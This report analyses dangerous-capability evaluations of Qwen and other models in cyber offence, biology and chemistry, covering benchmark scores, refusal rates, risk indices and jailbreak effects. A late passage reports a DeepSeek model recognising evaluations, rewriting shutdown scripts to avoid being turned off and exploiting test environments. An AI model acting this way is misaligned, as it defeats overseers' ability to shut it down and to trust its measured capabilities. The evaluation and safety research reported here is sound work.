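| PACEbench | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 | None given | 41.7 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

No model crossed the yellow line on either Cybench or PACEbench. The Cybench line is a safety score of 60, and a model has to solve at least 17 of the 40 tasks to fall below it. DeepSeek-R1 solved ten and Qwen3-32B solved seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer to the PACEbench line, which corresponds to a score of 50.

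Reasoning made more difference than security knowledge to how many practical tasks the models solved. Qwen2.5-7B answered 84 per cent of the CyberMetric knowledge questions correctly but solved nothing on Cybench or PACEbench. Qwen3-32B solved two Cybench tasks without reasoning and seven with it, though its knowledge scores hardly changed.

Most of the Cybench tasks that models solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes, but Qwen3-32B alone solved one that had taken 132 minutes. Qwen3-32B was also one of three models, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, that broke into the first machine in PACEbench's chained attack, though none reached the second.

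Liu and colleagues report that every model stayed on the safe side of both lines, but they are less certain of this than their summary suggests. They say they cannot rule out that frontier models have crossed the lines. They also found that safety scores in cyber offence declined gradually in newer models.

### Biological and chemical results from July 2025

The first seven rows of the biology table cover practical laboratory work. Only BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA, which both test troubleshooting, count towards the yellow line for that work. The other five, like ProtocolQA, come from LAB-Bench. Four of those five, on sequences, literature, supplementary material and databases, are meant to be taken with tools that the models didn't have, so the models' scores on them are probably too low.

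| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Human experts | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning scenarios | 18.2 | 12.1 | 21.2 | 38.7 | 21.2 / 24.2 | 24.2 / 21.2 | 60.0 | 45.5 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o4-mini) |
| Sequences | 31.2 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 41.0 | 40.2 / 32.3 | 39.9 / 36.3 | 79.0 | 62.7 (o4-mini) |
| Literature | 16.1 | 12.1 | 17.1 | 37.2 | 25.1 / 25.6 | 28.6 / 19.1 | 70.0 | 42.7 (o4-mini) |
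| Supplementary material | 3.7 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 17.1 | 7.3 / 7.3 | 15.9 / 8.5 | 85.0 | 37.8 (o4-mini) |
| Databases | 2.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 23.7 | 14.8 / 20.2 | 20.0 / 12.1 | 75.0 | 33.5 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| BioLP-bench | 8.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 | 21.6 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 18.9 / 15.4 | 38.4 | 45.1 (o4-mini) |
| ProtocolQA | 19.4 | 36.1 | 39.8 | 57.4 | 52.8 / 29.6 | 63.0 / 46.3 | 79.0 | 76.9 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| WMDP biology | 73.5 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 78.6 / 77.0 | 83.4 / 82.9 | 60.5 | 87.7 (o4-mini) |
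| Protein toxicity prediction | 64.9 | 76.7 | 82.2 | 85.5 | 84.7 / 47.1 | 86.4 / 80.4 | None given | 91.0 (o4-mini) |
| HarmfulQA, refusals | 64.0 | 38.0 | 59.6 | 41.4 | 66.0 / 82.8 | 35.7 / 79.1 | Not applicable | 100 (o4-mini and two Llama 3.1 models) |
| SOSBench biology, refusals | 12.9 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 17.8 | 19.2 / 22.0 | 19.0 / 31.8 | Not applicable | 95.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

The chemistry tests cover knowledge and refusals, but not laboratory troubleshooting.

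| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Human experts | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | 53.7 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 69.6 | 61.8 / 54.7 | 67.2 / 60.3 | 43.3 | 79.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety | 30.0 | 36.7 | 37.9 | 41.6 | 38.7 / 31.4 | 44.9 / 38.4 | None given | 47.7 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Molecular toxicity prediction | 45.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 60.5 | 57.4 / 55.6 | 55.7 / 55.3 | None given | 62.9 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
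| HarmfulQA, refusals | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 / 6.2 | 3.1 / 13.0 | Not applicable | 92.7 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| SOSBench chemistry, refusals | 31.1 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 33.7 | 47.9 / 47.6 | 41.8 / 72.2 | Not applicable | 93.9 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

Every Qwen model scored well below the experts in troubleshooting. Two other models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the experts on BioLP-bench but not on ProtocolQA, and their average scores stayed just on the safe side of the line. Liu and colleagues think more elicitation might have moved the best models across it.

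Every model in the study, even Qwen2.5-7B, outscored the experts on both WMDP tests of hazardous knowledge. Qwen3-32B with reasoning refused only 19 per cent of the biological requests in SOSBench, and Qwen2.5-72B refused only 1.3 per cent of the explicitly harmful chemistry questions in HarmfulQA. Under the laboratory's formulas, only Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4 count as safe in biology, and only Llama 3.1 8B does in chemistry.

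Most models' scores put them in the yellow zone for biological and chemical knowledge. Liu and colleagues conclude only that they cannot rule out that these models belong there, because they consider their yellow lines provisional and think a firm verdict needs detailed threat modelling. They also cite earlier studies in which models scoring 60 to 75 per cent on WMDP gave people no significant uplift over the internet alone, so a model can cross the yellow line without being much help to an attacker.

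### Qwen3-32B from raw score to zone

Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the strongest Qwen model on both cyber tests, and it was in the green zone on each. Its Cybench score of 17.5 gives a safety score of 82.5, above the threshold of 60. Its PACEbench score of 10 gives a safety score of 90, above the threshold of 50.

For biological troubleshooting, its error rates were 81.1 per cent on BioLP-bench and 37.0 per cent on ProtocolQA. The average, 59.1 per cent, is above the line of 41.3 per cent, so the model is in the green zone here as well.

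For biological knowledge, the calculation combines its error rates on WMDP and toxicity prediction with its two refusal rates:

(16.6 + 13.6 + 35.7 + 19.0) / 4 = 21.2

This is far below the line of 55 and the lowest result of any model in the study. The chemical calculation works the same way, with three error rates and two refusal rates:

(32.8 + 55.1 + 44.3 + 3.1 + 41.8) / 5 = 35.4

The line is 51.3, so Qwen3-32B falls on the yellow side in both subjects. The same arithmetic gives similar results for the other Qwen models:

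| Model | Cybench (line 60) | PACEbench (line 50) | Biological troubleshooting (line 41.3) | Biological knowledge (line 55) | Chemical knowledge (line 51.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.5 | 100 | 78.0 | 28.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5 | 100 | 71.0 | 32.3 | 40.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.0 | 100 | 60.5 | 22.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 95.0 | 100 | 67.5 | 30.5 | 38.8 |
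| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 100 | 100 | 80.7 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82.5 | 90.0 | 59.1 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 95.0 | 100 | 69.2 | 36.9 | 46.2 |

All eight rows are green in the first three columns and yellow in the last two. But the yellow results depend heavily on how often the models refuse requests. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B to refuse 95 per cent of the requests in both biological refusal tests, its safety score would rise to just over 55 and its result would turn green, even though its knowledge would be unchanged.

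Conversely, a model that knows nothing could be rated yellow. If it guessed every answer, getting 25 per cent on WMDP and perhaps 50 per cent on the toxicity questions, and refused as rarely as Qwen3-32B, its safety score would be about 45.

Users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so it makes more sense to compare only the models' knowledge scores with the expert scores used to set the line. In biology, Qwen3-32B's average error rate on the two knowledge tests is 15.1 per cent, against 29.8 for the experts, so it still crosses the line. In chemistry, its average is 44.1 per cent against 32.2, and neither it nor any other model in the study would cross. The chemical yellow zone in the 2025 results therefore mostly reflects weak refusals, while the biological one also reflects what the models know.

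### The February 2026 edition

The second edition covers newer models but fewer risks. Liu and colleagues updated the work on cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. They list the biological and chemical tests in their overview of the framework but report no new results for them. Concordia AI ran those tests in 2025, and none of its staff are among the 2026 authors, which may explain the gap. No later edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the laboratory's newest biological and chemical scores for Qwen still date from July 2025.

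The main change to the cyber tests is 17 new PACEbench scenarios, which bring the total to 32. PACEbench mixes vulnerable machines with secure ones, so a model has to work out which are worth attacking. Some earlier security tests make the attacker's job too easy by assuming that every target has a weakness.

The expanded version has 17 tasks with a single known flaw (up from nine), seven with several machines (up from three), and five chained attacks (up from one), in which the model must use one machine to reach the next. It has three firewall tasks instead of two, all with the kind of firewall that companies use, whereas one of the 2025 firewalls had a deliberate mistake in its rules. The laboratory also gave the multi-machine and chained tasks more weight. Because of these changes, scores on the new version are not comparable with those from 2025.

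Only one of the two Qwen models in this edition, the closed Qwen3-Max, has a PACEbench score. The table gives its results as percentages, next to the best of the nine other models.

| Tasks | Share of total score | Qwen3-Max | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single known flaw | 20% | 35.0 | 59.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Several machines | 30% | 26.0 | 37.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2) |
| Chained attack | 30% | 13.3 | 13.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
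| Firewall | 20% | 0 | 33.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, MiniMax-M2.1) |
| Overall | 100% | 19.0 | 33.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Qwen3-Max came third overall, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 16.1, and tied for first on chained attacks. The authors conclude that the risk of advanced autonomous cyberattacks remains low at this level of capability. They set no new yellow line for the expanded benchmark, but even the best model would not come close to crossing the old one.

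Some of the published figures are inconsistent with the text. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, yet their results table gives three models a score of 33.3 per cent, which is one task out of three. Their scoring rule counts each task as a complete success or a failure, so scores on the five chained attacks should be multiples of 20. Qwen3-Max scored 13.3, which suggests that the laboratory gave partial credit, perhaps for reaching the first machine. Qwen3-Max would still be third overall if the firewall results were all zero. But no model completed a chained attack, so under strict scoring every model would get zero on that part. Qwen3-Max's overall score would then drop to 14.8, level with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 and just behind MiniMax-M2.1. Small differences between models in this table are therefore not very reliable.

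The missing score for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 matters more because anyone can download that model. The laboratory's latest cyber result for an open Qwen model dates from July 2025 and is for Qwen3-32B.

### How well the lines and tests hold up

The cyber lines are the weakest part of the method. The laboratory proposed them based on the results it had just collected, and set both above the best score. It gives no human baseline or threat calculation to explain why danger should begin at a score of 40 per cent on Cybench rather than 20 or 60.

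A single task can also determine whether a model crosses the PACEbench line. In the 2025 version, the chained attack was worth 20 points, so completing it would have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 41.7 to 61.7, putting it in the yellow zone. Liu and colleagues describe the cyber lines as a preliminary reference and advise developers to strengthen protections even for models that are only approaching them.

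No test score defines the red lines. For cyber, the laboratory says that existing benchmarks are not comprehensive or realistic enough to measure a red line, and that the final judgement needs security experts. Its finding that no model crossed a red line is therefore a judgement about how limited the models seemed, rather than a measurement against a fixed standard.

The biological and chemical lines have a clearer basis, but it rests on little data. Each WMDP expert score comes from two specialists working without outside resources. For the toxicity tests and ChemBench, the laboratory had no expert results and assumed that experts would score 80 per cent. The best model results in chemistry were well below that, at 47.7 and 62.9 per cent. If real experts would also score around 50 per cent, the chemical line is too lenient on knowledge.

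HarmfulQA, one of the chemical refusal tests, also looks doubtful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 93.9 per cent of SOSBench's chemical requests but only 29.5 per cent of HarmfulQA's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 75.4 and 4.2 per cent respectively. Because these usually cautious models answered most of HarmfulQA's questions, many of the questions may be less dangerous than the test's name suggests. Qwen's very low refusal rates on HarmfulQA are still worse than most, but they are weaker evidence of recklessness than they first appear.

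The tests can overstate or understate the risk of real attacks. Multiple-choice questions are easier than the open-ended problems an attacker faces, and the testers acknowledge that such questions represent real threats poorly. The testers also made little effort to draw out the models' full capabilities. They allowed 30 messages on Cybench, ran most biological and chemical tests once and did not try the prompts that a determined attacker might use. They accept that this may understate the risk. They also ran no uplift trials of their own and had no access to more sensitive private tests, such as the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

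The cyber tests also omit malware writing and advanced social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people rather than machines, because Liu and colleagues lacked the time and resources. They note that a controlled test cannot reproduce the size and unpredictability of real networks.

The laboratory's method starts with a threat analysis, which helps it choose tests and justify some of the lines, but a model's zone depends only on its scores. In the Cybench experiment, "environment" comes to mean the test sandbox rather than the setting in which an attacker would use the model. As a result, open and closed models face the same yellow lines, although only closed models have a company monitoring their use.

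Concordia AI later addressed this problem in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it published with the Chinese model developer Z.AI in November 2026 as a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. The new framework keeps the yellow and red lines and adds societal resilience as a fourth element of the threat analysis. It also recommends that capability tests trigger extra precautions earlier for models with open weights. By that standard, the 2025 lines are too lenient for the six Qwen models, which all had open weights.

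Concordia AI co-wrote the framework for the 2025 study, carried out the biological and chemical tests and had staff among the report's leaders and contributors. Nobody outside the project checked the choice of lines. The report discloses Concordia AI's role, and the arrangement is no reason to suspect bias for or against Alibaba. But Concordia AI also publishes its own Risk Index, so where the index and the Shanghai report agree about Qwen, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

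## Concordia AI's Risk Index and Qwen's place in it

Concordia AI's Risk Index rates a model in one area of risk by combining its capabilities with how safely it behaves. Concordia AI publishes the index on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025. The first edition covered 15 leading developers and four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control over AI systems.

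Concordia AI built the platform because developers test their own models in different ways, usually with no outside check, and because most outside studies happen only once. The Shanghai study, for example, has no biological or chemical scores for Qwen after July 2025. A platform that tests every new release can show a trend, provided the tests and the scoring stay the same.

### From test results to an index

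In each area, a model gets a Capability Score from tests of ability and a Safety Score from tests such as refusal benchmarks. The Risk Index rises with the Capability Score and falls with the Safety Score.

Many of the tests are the same as in the Shanghai study. The biology tests include BioLP-bench, two parts of LAB-Bench (on cloning and on DNA and protein sequences) and the refusal test SOSBench. The chemical tests include WMDP's chemistry questions and SOSBench. For cyber, the platform uses WMDP's security questions, Cybench and the part of CyberSecEval 2 that measures whether a model can exploit a weakness in a program. It also uses StrongReject, which tries 31 jailbreak methods on each model.

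The simplest formula that behaves like the index multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety:

R = C × (1 − S/100)

R is the index, C is the Capability Score and S is the Safety Score. Both scores are out of 100. Concordia AI's own formula and weights may differ, so the figures below are illustrations, not its published ratings.

Concordia AI ran the biological tests for the Shanghai study, so the formula can be applied to real Qwen scores. Qwen3-32B with reasoning scored 24.2 on cloning, 39.9 on sequences and 18.9 on BioLP-bench, an average of 27.7. It refused 19.0 per cent of SOSBench's biological requests, so its index is 27.7 × 0.81, or 22.4. The table gives the same calculation for two other cases and for a hypothetical successor that is more capable and much more likely to refuse.

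| Model | Capability | Safety | Index | Index without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.6 | 33.1 | 11.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 24.3 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 27.7 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Invented successor | 45.0 | 80.0 | 9.0 | 45.0 |

The index doubles from Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3-32B with reasoning. Most of the increase comes from capability, which is 1.67 times as high. The share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse also rises, from 66.9 to 81.0 per cent, which multiplies the index by a further 1.21.

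In chemistry, refusals have a much larger effect. Qwen3-32B scored 67.2 on WMDP's chemistry questions with reasoning and 60.3 without, a drop of about a tenth. But it refused 41.8 per cent of SOSBench's chemical requests with reasoning and 72.2 per cent without. On these two tests alone, switching reasoning off cuts the index from 39.1 to 16.8, mostly because the model refuses more requests.

Concordia AI also compares models without merging the two scores, which avoids having to decide how many points of safety make up for a point of capability. It identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In the first report, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which were far more capable than the others but only about as safe.

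### Qwen in the first report

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered the previous year. Qwen's indices for cyber, biological and chemical risk rose early in that period and then fell, as did those of DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. This finding applies to the Qwen family as a whole, not to a named version.

Across all developers, the highest index that any model had reached so far rose by 31 per cent for cyber, 38 per cent for biology and 17 per cent for chemistry. This record can never fall, and a single very risky release can raise it even if every other model is getting safer. The rise is therefore compatible with Qwen's decline and is not evidence that a typical model became riskier.

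The illustrative figures for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B fit the early part of Qwen's path. The later fall could have several causes, such as Alibaba training newer models to refuse more often or a change in the mix of models it releases. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes, and a small model or one without reasoning usually has a lower index than a large reasoning model. In the biological example, switching off reasoning lowers Qwen3-32B's index by 26 per cent.

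A real loss of hazardous ability is the least likely explanation, because Qwen's general scientific scores were rising steeply and Qwen3-Max later did well on Shanghai AI Laboratory's expanded cyber test.

The best scores on the platform's capability tests also rose quickly over the year:

| Test | Best score a year earlier | Best score in the 2025 Q3 report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber | 68.9 | 88.0 |
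| CyberSecEval 2, exploiting weaknesses | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| Cybench | 25.0 | 40.0 |

A Cybench score of 40.0 means solving 16 of the 40 tasks, one fewer than it takes to cross the Shanghai yellow line. No model in the Shanghai study a few months earlier had solved as many.

In biology, four models beat the human experts on BioLP-bench, twice as many as in the Shanghai study in July. Two beat them on the cloning test, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. On the sequence test, GPT-5 scored 71.5 against the experts' 79. QwQ-32B had the best Qwen score on that test in the Shanghai study, at 41.0. Chemical knowledge had improved only slightly. Models differed little on WMDP's chemistry questions, so differences in their chemical indices probably come mostly from refusals.

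Only 15 per cent of models on the platform refused more than 80 per cent of SOSBench's biological requests, and 35 per cent refused fewer than 20 per cent. Based on their refusal rates in the Shanghai study, Qwen2.5-7B, QwQ-32B and the reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B would be in the bottom group. Thirty per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of SOSBench's chemical requests, a level that no Qwen model reached in the Shanghai study.

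Resistance to jailbreaks also varied. On StrongReject, where a higher score means stronger safeguards, 40 per cent of models scored above 80 and 20 per cent scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout, so at least some Qwen results must have been lower.

### Why a falling index can hide rising capability

The Claude and GPT families had consistently low Risk Indices in all four areas, even though some of their models had among the strongest biological results on the platform. Their indices were low because the models refused harmful requests and resisted jailbreaks. That is a reasonable way to rate closed models, but a low index is a poor guide to what they could do for someone who got past the refusals.

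The same thing can happen over time within one family. Under the simple formula, a model twice as capable as its predecessor has a lower index if the share of harmful requests it answers has dropped by more than half. If that share fell from 40 per cent to 15 per cent, for example, the index would fall by a quarter even though capability had doubled. The index falls further for the invented successor in the table, whose capability is 63 per cent higher than that of Qwen3-32B with reasoning and whose index is 60 per cent lower.

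The last column of the table is more useful for open weights. Once a user has trained the refusals away, the Safety Score is close to zero and the index roughly equals the Capability Score. The invented successor then has the highest index of the four instead of the lowest. Qwen's falling index in 2025 may have been good news for people who used the models through Alibaba's service, but it doesn't show that the downloaded weights were safer.

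Concordia AI found that open and closed models had broadly similar capability and safety, except in biology, where open models scored notably lower. Equal Safety Scores do not mean equal protection, because the developer of a closed model can correct a weakness for every user at once. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a correction to an open-weight model works only if the people running the model install it.

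Further training can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. The framework cites research in which training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. This is a particular problem for Qwen because it has so many derivative models. The Safety Score for Alibaba's own release is a poor guide to how those derivatives behave, though its Capability Score probably applies to many of them.

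Refusals arguably deserve some weight even in open models, because most users will never try to remove them and, according to the framework, running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A Safety Score would then count for more with Qwen3.8-Max than with the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. But if just one capable group removes the refusals and publishes the altered weights, everyone else can download them, and the original Safety Score is no longer relevant to anyone who wants to misuse the model.

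### The 2026 editions

Concordia AI released its report for the first quarter of 2026 in late May. The headline in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. This finding is about frontier models in general, not Qwen in particular. Better safeguards lower the misuse indices, so if Qwen followed the trend, its indices could have fallen again while its knowledge of biology or hacking grew.

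The next edition, by contrast, reported sharply higher risk. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. On 12 August, AI Safety in China ran the headline "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold".

The headline does not identify the threshold or the models, so it is not evidence that a Qwen model crossed it. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to capability alone or to the combined index, which matters greatly for an open model. A model that crossed a capability threshold, such as expert performance on a laboratory test, would still have that capability after someone removed its refusals. A model could cross a threshold on the combined index simply because it refuses too little, as many weak models do.

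A change of method probably explains part of the rise. In the 2025 report, the record indices for misuse had grown by 17 to 38 per cent in a year, and several tests left little room for higher scores. The best scores were already 88.0 on WMDP's cyber questions and 91.7 on CyberSecEval 2. With safeguards against misuse also improving, the old tests and formula seem unlikely to have produced a severalfold rise in those areas.

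A new way of measuring safety could raise the Risk Index without any change in the models. Under the simple formula, if a model's Safety Score drops from 80 to 40 because testers use better jailbreaks, its index triples.

Some of the increase may still be real. When earlier models score close to zero on a hard test, a few successes are enough to multiply the result. The first complete attacks on the 32-step cyber range, for example, came in April 2026. Scoring the same older models under both versions of the platform would separate progress from a change of method. Without that comparison, Qwen's decline in 2025 and the jump in 2026 should not be read as a single trend.

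### A full study of a single model

A study of a single model can go deeper than an index, which needs the same quick tests for dozens of models. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a recent example, covers the platform's four areas and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek, one of Alibaba's Chinese rivals, commissioned the study.

Concordia AI tested the model with and without additional guardrails, using both standard benchmarks and red-teaming. It compared the results with those of DeepSeek's previous version, V4 Pro 0424, and of three models from other companies: GLM 5.3 from Z.AI, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. It also looked for signs that the model had seen the test questions in training and read the logs for refusals on capability tasks, because refusals would have made the model look weaker than it was.

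The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open models in all five areas. The main misuse concerns were in cyber and biology:

- **Cyber:** the model can help a person find and exploit security flaws, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology:** it beats human experts on some benchmarks and may make tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting and reading DNA sequences easier for people who lack the knowledge.
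- **Chemistry:** it knows a good deal, but it does not match the strongest models tested in advanced reasoning or in knowledge of hazardous compounds.

The model's safeguards were much better than its predecessor's, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its replies. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area where they helped least, they seem to have restored less than half of the loss.

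These results show how much a Safety Score depends on test conditions. Under the simple formula, a hypothetical model with a Capability Score of 50 and a Safety Score of 80 on plain requests has an index of 10. If jailbreaks lower its Safety Score by 40 to 65 points, the index rises to between 30 and 42.5. The higher range applies to a person running downloaded weights with no external filter, which is why Concordia AI warns that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use.

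Concordia AI tested the model through an API (a connection for sending requests to a hosted model), so the study doesn't show what an attacker could do by retraining the open weights. Turning off the external guardrails leaves the model's trained refusals in place, but retraining could weaken them. The reported jailbreak results are therefore better evidence about a hosted model or an unmodified download than about a version someone has deliberately altered.

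The model often showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, especially on two tests of loss of control. In one kind of test, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI advises caution with these results, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Concordia AI also noticed that the model had some tendency to search for answers or exploit the test environment instead of solving the problem, which can inflate a capability score.

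Under the terms of the commission, Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome. These terms rule out the most obvious kinds of interference, but an evaluator that depends on commissions may still want the next developer to see it as reasonable to work with.

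Concordia AI also partnered on the open-weight framework with Z.AI, whose GLM 5.3 is in the comparison, and three of the assessment's five authors contributed to that framework. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the results, but they are relevant to anyone ranking DeepSeek's model against GLM.

### The lack of an equivalent study of Qwen

The DeepSeek assessment does not show even roughly how Qwen compares, because none of the comparison models came from Alibaba. Qwen3.8-Max had been available to download since August, three months before the assessment appeared. Because it was left out, "the best open models" in the study's conclusion should not be taken to include it.

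No equivalent study of a Qwen model seems to have come out by early December 2026. Such gaps are common among Chinese developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covering 857 models that Alibaba and eight other companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, although the companies may have tested them privately.

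The percentage makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. It includes releases from years when hardly anyone ran such tests, and it counts every release equally, though a small model from 2022 needs less scrutiny than Qwen3.8-Max.

The closest thing to an official Chinese test of Alibaba's models comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry. In November 2025, CAICT published results, summarised by AI Safety in China, for 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated the risk of two models as high, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

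In tests where the user described a program in words, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced jailbreaks. When testers asked for existing code to be rewritten for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time.

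CAICT published the ratings as totals, so they do not show how any Qwen version did. If Alibaba supplied at least five of the 15 models, at least one of its models must have been rated medium or high, since only four models did better. That rating would still be hard to interpret, because CAICT's evaluation covers malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, as well as misuse. A model could presumably get a poor rating for writing unreliable code, which would make it less useful to someone planning an attack.

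CAICT may eventually test Qwen models for biological or chemical risks as well. In February 2026, it added misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new version. As AI Safety in China notes, CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, so even a thorough test might not produce a public score for Qwen.

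Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does publish results for named models, with a separate report on each of 78. Its biological and chemical benchmarks, which cover 54 models each, measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance is 6.2 per cent in biology and 5.7 per cent in chemistry. For an open Qwen model, such figures would measure only its safeguards.

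## Biological and chemical tests of Qwen by other groups

The fullest set of recent biological scores for an open Qwen model comes from Reflection AI, an American competitor of Alibaba. Reflection AI introduced its first open model, Beam, in November 2026, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models, including Qwen3.8-Max. Most of the biological tests come from SecureBio, a research organisation that works on preventing pandemics.

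Developers usually have little reason to bring out the best in a rival's model, but Reflection AI had an incentive to do so. It argues that Beam adds no material risk because comparable open models are already available, and that argument is stronger if those models score well. It ran each model at its highest reasoning setting and repeated every automated test three times. Scores from a group with no stake in the result would still be better evidence.

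### What the virology test measures

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. They developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions are about practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as an experiment that has gone wrong, and many include an image. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

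In the version that Reflection AI used, each question comes with four to ten statements. The model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, and there is no partial credit:

accuracy = questions with exactly the right selection / all questions

Guessing hardly helps. With four statements there are 15 possible selections, and with ten there are 1,023, compared with four on a WMDP question.

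*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. o3 also beat 94 per cent of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The scoring may exaggerate this gap. Suppose every question had six statements, and a person's judgements of them were independent. Someone who judged 78 per cent of statements correctly would get all six right on about 22 per cent of questions (0.78⁶). Someone who judged 90 per cent correctly would do so on about 53 per cent. A model with more than twice the experts' score could therefore be making about half as many errors per statement.

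In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench. VCT's questions target tacit knowledge, which scientists usually pick up through experience, and are meant to have answers that can't be found online. WMDP is more like a science quiz. LAB-Bench's troubleshooting questions use public protocols with errors added, so a real attacker could look up the correct version.

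But a VCT question describes the problem for the model, as other written troubleshooting tests do, and lists possible answers. The model doesn't have to obtain a virus, keep cells alive or carry out its own advice. A high score is good evidence that a model could help someone already working in a laboratory who gets stuck, but it provides little evidence about the many other steps involved in making a weapon. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) treat the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question.

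### Qwen3.8-Max's biological scores

Three other SecureBio tests cover related knowledge. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. Both use the same format as VCT. World-Class Biology (WCB) has open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Reflection AI had three other AI models mark the WCB answers against a rubric. OpenAI used all three tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its study of its own open models.

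The table gives Reflection AI's results for Qwen3.8-Max. The scores for Western models come from SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations in June 2026, about six weeks before Qwen3.8-Max came out.

| Test | Questions given to Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max (%) | Human experts (%) | Leading Western model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
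| MBCT | 200 | 59 | Median below 33 | About 60 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| HPCT | 100 | 60 | Median below 31 | 64.7 (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| WCB | 96 | 43.4 | Mean below 14 | 68 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
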